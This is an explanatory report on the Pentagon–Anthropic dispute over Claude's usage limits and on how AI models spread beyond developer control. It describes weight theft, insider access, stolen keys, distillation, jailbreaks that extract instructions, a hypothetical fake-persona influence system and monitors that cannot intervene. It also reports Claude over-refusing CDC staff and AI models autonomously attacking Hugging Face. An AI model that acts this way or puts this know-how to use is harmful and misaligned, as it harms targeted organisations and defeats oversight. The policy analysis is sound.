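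A question about the use of Claude in a military operation helped start the dispute. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's negotiations, complained that an Anthropic executive had put the question to a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Michael wrote that the contract with that company clearly permitted the use, and that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Its chief executive, Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to what had happened. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive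 had been asking about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the job.

Intermediaries also make a supplier hard to remove. After the Pentagon's decision against Anthropic, more than a hundred of the company's business customers asked what it meant for them. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know which rules applied to products made using Claude.

### Maven and the Minab strike

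The best-known product in which the military reportedly used Claude is Maven, a targeting system that began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognize objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when thousands of employees protested and the company decided not to renew its contract. Palantir became the main supplier. Its version combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and suggests targets to officers.

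The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

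Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military also says humans make the final decisions. Amodei's answer about Claude's role is consistent with evidence in court that Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts. Anthropic's rules forbid lethal autonomous warfare, but without seeing the prompts it has no way to check how much the humans actually decide.

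A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. That doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, since many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen targets before the war. But the statement "a human makes the final decision" would be true whether that person checked a suggested target carefully or approved it without time to question it.

### What the usage policies allow

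Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit ordinary customers from hacking other people's systems or monitoring people without their consent, and restrict deceptive political campaigns. xAI's policy is much shorter and mostly tells users to obey the law and avoid harming people.

The developers have loosened their rules for governments. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses. In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected agencies analyze foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, domestic surveillance, weapons design and malicious hacking. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. By January 2026, the policy the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection,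 activities for which a private customer would lose its account.

### Enforcing a rule on a network the developer cannot see

Anthropic cannot police the use of its models on the Pentagon's classified systems as it polices ordinary customers' accounts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. Lin described Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon as a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

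A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and it will refuse them on any network. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The episode shows that training can block a government customer, but also that it is a clumsy way to enforce a contract, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will refuse a disease expert too.

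The Pentagon accused Anthropic of being able to control a deployed model, so Anthropic had reason to say in court that it could not. But this lack of control also weakens its usage policy. If the military had broken the two limits, Anthropic would probably have found out from a partner, a leak or a newspaper, if at all.

### The two limits

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

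Amodei defended the limits in emails to Michael between December and March, mostly on practical grounds. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude could collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

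He also made a moral case publicly in January, in a long essay calling for a hard line against democracies' abuse of AI. On January 9 Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, under a heading that dismissed "utopian idealism".

They met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would name it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defense. The second threat implied that the military needed the same company that the first would label a risk.

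Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him the power to order this boycott.

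### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war, and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations and took the dispute to the press.

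Michael later explained the "approval role" by saying that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The Pentagon's objection to this rule was reasonable, because to an officer in the middle of an operation, having to call a company in San Francisco amounts to a veto. Anthropic may have meant the rule as flexibility.

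The evidence did not support the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude. The company gave evidence that a deployed model is static, that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that nobody at Anthropic can access it after deployment. The government offered nothing to contradict this. Its lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might quietly build its own moral judgments into the next version.

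Michael's conduct is also hard to reconcile with his memo. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Reuters called the move unprecedented.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
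|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Struck down the label, August 27, 2026 | Upheld the label 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Did Anthropic's conduct fit the law? | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage and the company had stated its terms openly | Yes, because the company shapes how Claude behaves, whatever its motives |
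| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refused contract term |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She pointed out that the Pentagon's risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, although Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. She blocked the designation, Hegseth's boycott and Trump's government-wide ban. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

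The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other label while it considered the case. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny, he accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch. Katsas answered that Anthropic trains each new version and that the military cannot use models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him raising the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

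Katsas's reading of the 2018 law could reach any AI developer, because they all train their models and the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's training as the source of the risk. Yet training is the only limit that a developer can build into a model it will never see again. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" alongside neighboring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception, which an honest and open contract restriction does not involve. Under a broader reading, she warned, the company that replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

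The two courts' readings of their statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one, but their conclusions about speech conflict. Hegseth's threat to apply the label unless Anthropic accepted a contract term supports the appeals court. Michael's memo and Hegseth's announcement support Lin, because Michael listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons for the risk and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. Officials probably wanted both to get the term accepted and to make an example of the company.

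### Where the case stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It mainly argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would likely agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

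Until then, the label under the 2018 law remains in effect. It stops contractors from using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work, as MeriTalk explained in April. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with those contractors' other customers. Anthropic had told her that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect.

The government has meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. The company briefed officials on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

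### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's order. It published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract also refers to existing laws on surveillance. After criticism, OpenAI added within days that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

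OpenAI's contract covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits, but its limit on weapons depends on the government's own rules. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, the contract's limit would relax too. Anthropic wanted a limit that would not change with Pentagon policy.

OpenAI says it has better means of enforcement because it runs its models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety systems in place and involves staff with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed such protections as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, and outsiders cannot test either claim. If OpenAI's description is accurate, though, the Pentagon let OpenAI, which had agreed to the Pentagon's wording, keep more technical control over a model in use than Anthropic had.

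xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, Axios reported. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful decisions. That reads more like a statement of intent than a limit.

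Some OpenAI and Google employees, however, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Lin cited 38 AI workers who warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

### Who should decide what is allowed

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, hold hearings or cut off money, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product may support, a few executives gain a say in war that the Constitution gives to the president and Congress. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made this point after the D.C. Circuit's April order, saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department.

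The problem is worse when the military depends on the vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor supplying something the military relies on while reserving control over lawful uses of it. Soldiers who have planned around a tool need to know that it will work, and "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are vague enough that a company and an officer could disagree in good faith about what they mean.

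Anthropic's defenders point out that the company never claimed a right to be on the battlefield. They argue that a company may refuse to sell what it thinks is unsafe or wrong, and may state its conditions before anyone signs a contract. The developer also knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't, including how often it fails. Its warnings about what the product can't do are therefore useful to the Pentagon, which can look for another supplier if it still needs the capability.

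In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) argues that giving the Pentagon what it wanted would have required Anthropic to create new models that would do things the company objects to. In *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a 2023 First Amendment case, the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a web designer to make wedding sites whose message she rejected. Whether training a model is expression in the same sense is an open question, and Anthropic did not rest its case on this argument.

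The accountability argument works less well for the uses that worried Anthropic. The government's own lawyers initially decide what counts as "lawful", a court may never review a secret program, and voters cannot hold officials accountable for programs they do not know about. The argument for letting suppliers set limits also has a weakness, because a company's ethical limits can change with its management or finances. Anthropic went from forbidding malicious hacking in 2024 to permitting offensive cyber operations by 2026.

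Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. That would have settled the dispute over the two clauses with little disruption. When Google left Maven in 2018, the Pentagon found a new supplier and made no designation against Google. The remaining dispute was over whether the government may also cut a company off from its other defense customers for refusing its terms.

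Neither of the two limits covers covert propaganda aimed at foreigners, such as the military's campaign against Chinese vaccines or the influence work for which Special Operations Command wants AI agents. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions still banned disinformation campaigns, but the company did not go to court over that ban.

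## Which routes of spread apply to AI models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how a paying customer may use a model. A developer also has to think about people it never sold to, and it has more that they might want than a maker of exploits does: the model weights, the accounts that give access to a hosted model, the prompts and agent software that customers build around it, and the knowledge of the developer's staff. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of the developer's model.

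### Stolen weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so a breach that took the weights would do to a developer roughly what the 2015 breach did to Hacking Team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but outsiders would see no sign of a theft if the thief kept the weights for private use. Hackers have also got into AI companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the developers' defenses, mentions one who reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

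The size of the weights gives some protection, since a defender may notice someone moving that much data out of a data center. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compressing the model makes theft more feasible. Compression usually reduces quality somewhat, but a persona firm could accept that loss.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many safeguards are in a model's weights, so a thief could also remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. A copy of the weights on a classified network is one more target for thieves. Such networks are much harder to reach from outside, but Peter Williams, who worked on Trenchant's air-gapped network, still stole from it.

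### Insiders and borrowed logins

An insider can give others access to a model without taking the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited release of Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for the public because of its hacking abilities. A small group in a private online forum was using it the same day. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. These reports don't describe a sale, but the case shows that a supplier's employee could give strangers access to a restricted model within hours.

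An employee could also ask such a model to find a zero-day and sell the result to a broker like Operation Zero. Nobody has publicly reported such a sale. It could be harder to detect than Williams's thefts, because the seller would not need to copy the firm's files. The best evidence would be the record of what the employee asked the model, and on a classified network the government, not the developer, holds that record.

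Criminals also steal access directly. Anthropic found that hackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group had stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

### Resale through integrators

Defense customers often get a model through another firm, as the Pentagon got Claude through Palantir. That firm could sell access to the model, or a tool built on it, to another client. No defense integrator is publicly known to have done this, but the commercial market shows how it could work. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies of evading the limits on American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the companies reached the models through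 cloud providers, aggregators, proxies and gray markets. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes "transfer stations" that resell access cheaply.

A developer that sells through an aggregator may not know who is using its model. An integrator's resale would be harder to spot, because the integrator has a legitimate account and can mix one client's work with another's. The integrator may not need to resell the model, because a persona platform can work with any model a new client connects to it.

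### Staff, prompts and agent software

Few people know how to train a leading model, and a foreign government might pay a great deal to hire one of them. Running a persona or surveillance system with a model takes much less skill, as Mali's Lakana 360 platform showed. A researcher who leaves an AI developer therefore poses a greater risk than an operator who leaves a persona firm. The American ban on working for foreign intelligence services applies to people leaving certain intelligence posts, so it does not cover someone who has only worked for a private developer.

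The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies, which may include help with vetting staff. Vetting may catch a spy but does little about an honest employee who later takes a better job offer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers the more familiar insider threat, in which an employee makes an unauthorized copy of the weights.

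Models are harder to capture than exploits, because the target of an AI-run campaign sees only the messages, not the model. Outsiders are more likely to capture the prompts and agent software, which are often plain text. For example, the Russian espionage group that had the DarkSword exploits ran much of its hacking through files of written instructions for Claude. Anyone who got those files would have much of the group's method.

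If a persona replies to strangers automatically, a suspicious person can also try to trick it into revealing its instructions. Developers have faced a similar problem. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign firms of "using jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information" from American models, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*.

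### Copying a model through its answers

Imitation is the route of spread with the strongest evidence. A rival can copy a general method, as hackers have done with AI agents, or train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) traced the original technique to Google researchers in 2015 and said that academics may legitimately use it on commercial models if they are not building a competitor.

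Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary customer could easily produce. The agencies' September advisory named six Chinese companies. It alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

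The accusers have a commercial or national interest, and the American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work. Kratsios conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. But the firm that trains the new model decides which safeguards to include. A persona contractor could distil a model this way on a small scale by having a hosted model write thousands of sample comments, training an open-weight model on them and closing its account.

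### One persona system, three deployments

Suppose a military command hires a contractor for influence work abroad, and a subcontractor builds the software. It runs 500 personas, as many as the Air Force wanted in 2010, with AI agents that read conversations and write the replies. The risk depends heavily on where the model runs:

| | Model hosted by its developer | Copy on a classified network | Open-weight model on the subcontractor's machines |
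|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see misuse | The developer and the subcontractor | The government and anyone it allows to read the logs | The subcontractor, and its customer if the contract requires logs |
| Who can stop it | The developer, by closing the account, or the customer | The government | The subcontractor, or the customer by ending the contract |
| What still works after a leak | Prompts, personas and agent software with another model, and a stolen key until someone cancels it | Prompts and agent software with another model, and the model itself if the weights leak | Everything |

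In all three cases social media companies can also see the posts and remove the accounts, as Twitter and Meta did in 2022.

The developer of the hosted model would have to recognize the persona system from the content of its requests, because it would send relatively few of them. If each persona posted five times a day and each post took one exchange, the system would need more than 17 years to reach the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's distillation case. Instructions to give an account a false nationality would be a clue. If the subcontractor asked only for translations, the developer would see much less. The developer may also have agreed to let this customer run influence operations. It could then struggle to tell whether the personas were addressing foreigners, as the contract required, or voters at home.

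On a classified network, the developer could not see even the instructions given to the model. But such a network normally has no direct connection to the public internet, so someone has to move the finished posts out, and an official could check them at that step. The prompts and software that the subcontractor keeps on its own computers are the most likely to leak. The model's weights are less likely to leak, but a leak of them would be permanent.

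The subcontractor can remove an open-weight model's refusals, train the model on its own most successful posts and keep the whole system when the contract ends. It could then sell a working product to politicians and ministries, the same kinds of customers that bought SCL's methods.

### How models differ from exploits

Adobe's patches disabled Hacking Team's Flash exploits, but the developer of a stolen AI model cannot patch the thief's copy. Although newer models will overtake that copy, in three years it will still write posts for fake personas as well as it did on the day of the theft. Vendors can patch the software flaws it finds, but the thief can use it to look for more.

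A hosted model is easier to control than an exploit that a customer runs on its own servers. The developer can log each request and withdraw access in minutes. NSO has some of this power over Pegasus customers, but says it cannot see their data.

Exploits also have narrower uses than AI models. Coruna is useful only for breaking into iPhones running certain versions of iOS, so an export official can tell what it is for. But a persona firm can buy the same AI subscription as a school, and nobody has to build the model for deception. Rules that cover only the AI product, and not how customers use it, will therefore miss most of the risk.

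All six routes involve a person taking or copying a tool. AI agents can also do harm outside their developer's control without anyone taking them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack.

### Security, customer checks and contracts

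In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 should stop cybercrime gangs and insiders, and Level 5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at about Level 3, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, put most of them between Levels 2 and 3. Both are outside estimates, because the developers do not publish their level. A company with defense customers needs more than Level 3 because it is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for data centers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

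Anthropic says it protects its weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard behind those controls to exclude sophisticated insiders. The standard might well not cover someone like Williams, who had full access to the network and years to use it. Stronger security would not prevent distillation or resale, because both use access the developer has granted.

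Developers can control that access by checking their customers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But the 24,000 fraudulent accounts show how easily a determined customer can hide. Checks should work better in defense, where buyers are fewer and use their real names. The developer also has to ask who else a contractor works for, since an approved firm may have clients the developer would reject.

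Contract terms can extend that question to subcontractors. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for contracts that use language models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the main contractor would have to pass the rules on to the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider, and report any known violation by one of them within 72 hours. Suppliers could not sell the government's data or train models on it. In the persona example, these rules would forbid the subcontractor from reusing the command's prompts for another client and make the main contractor responsible for checking.

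The same draft would make misuse by the government harder to see. It requires "eyes off" processing, which means that technical controls keep suppliers' staff from viewing government data and that logs do not record it. The developer could still run automated checks, but no employee could read the conversation that triggered one. The draft also forbids models to refuse work because of a supplier's own policies, though it cannot require the supplier to retrain them. The secrecy has a good reason, since an employee who reads government files could leak them, but it would make the use of a hosted model nearly as hard for its developer to monitor as the use of a copy on a classified network.

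GSA has described the clause as a draft for comment. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several changes from an earlier version but called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers may have no contract with the people who download their models, so they have no obvious way to pass the rules on or enforce them.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a fielded AI system, or change it substantially without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations described termination as the backstop for the ban on "kill switches". The ban is understandable for a system that soldiers depend on, but it removes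 the developer's power to withdraw a hosted model, which is the main safety advantage such a model has over an exploit. The government would need its own means of shutting the system down, and someone independent to tell it when to do so.

### Audits, export controls and in-house models

Existing audit plans mostly let the government examine its suppliers. The GSA draft would let agencies test models for bias, truthfulness and safety without revealing the tests. S&P Global reported that during Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, the government had no evidence that the company could change Claude on Pentagon systems, but said an audit was under way.

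An audit of how the customer uses the model would be more useful against misuse. An inspector with a security clearance could read logs on a classified network that the developer cannot see. In the open-weight version of the persona system, an audit may be the only way to find out what the subcontractor is doing, and it works only if the contract requires the subcontractor to keep logs. The inspector should come from outside the firm, unlike the one at Trenchant.

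Export controls are better suited to model weights than to a hosted model's answers. A government can require a license to send a copy of a model abroad, but a hosted model's answers can reach a customer who has lied about their location. In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to The Next Web. Controls on advanced chips can limit someone who already has the weights, since a model needs hardware to run. Geedge's researchers complained of a chip shortage in 2024. Chip controls would do less to limit a persona firm, which needs far less computing power than a national surveillance system.

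Agencies could avoid suppliers by building their own models, which the White House memorandum allows where commercial products do not suit the mission. This would remove most of the risk of resale, because an agency has no other clients. The risk of a breach or a dishonest insider would remain, as the NSA's loss of EternalBlue showed, and nobody outside the government could refuse a request. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the government cannot "outbuild the frontier", meaning the leading developers. Agencies that want independence will more likely adapt an open-weight model, which the memorandum also encourages.

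### If anyone can download a model

One objection is that a customer that Anthropic or OpenAI bans can download an open-weight model the same day, so the developers' restraint may achieve little beyond losing them business. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it close the gap with the United States. Distillation strengthens the objection because it may pass some of a hosted model's abilities to a model that anyone can download.

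For persona work the objection is largely right. The Dark Clark group used ChatGPT mainly to translate, edit and write reports, and open-weight models can do these things well. Banning open-weight models would also have drawbacks for defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company analyzed the evidence from the July attack on its own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so none of the attackers' data, or the credentials it contained, had to leave the company.

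People still go to great trouble to use hosted models, which suggests that free downloads are not as good. Criminals steal keys, the man in Bangladesh rotated among 29 accounts, and Chinese developers allegedly created thousands of false accounts. This evidence is incomplete because operators who switched to open-weight models no longer appear in reports by the hosted models' developers. Hosted models also create a record of misuse, without which the public would know little about LKM or BBS.

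How much restraint helps depends on the task. A few months' lead hardly matters for writing comments, but it matters a lot for finding zero-days, because software makers can use those months to fix the flaws. Contractors working for the US government would have less freedom to switch models than a private persona firm, because the GSA draft would rule out models whose developers are under the control of an adversary government, which probably excludes many Chinese ones.

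Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, and it attributes this to its safeguards. However, it can report only the misuse it detected.
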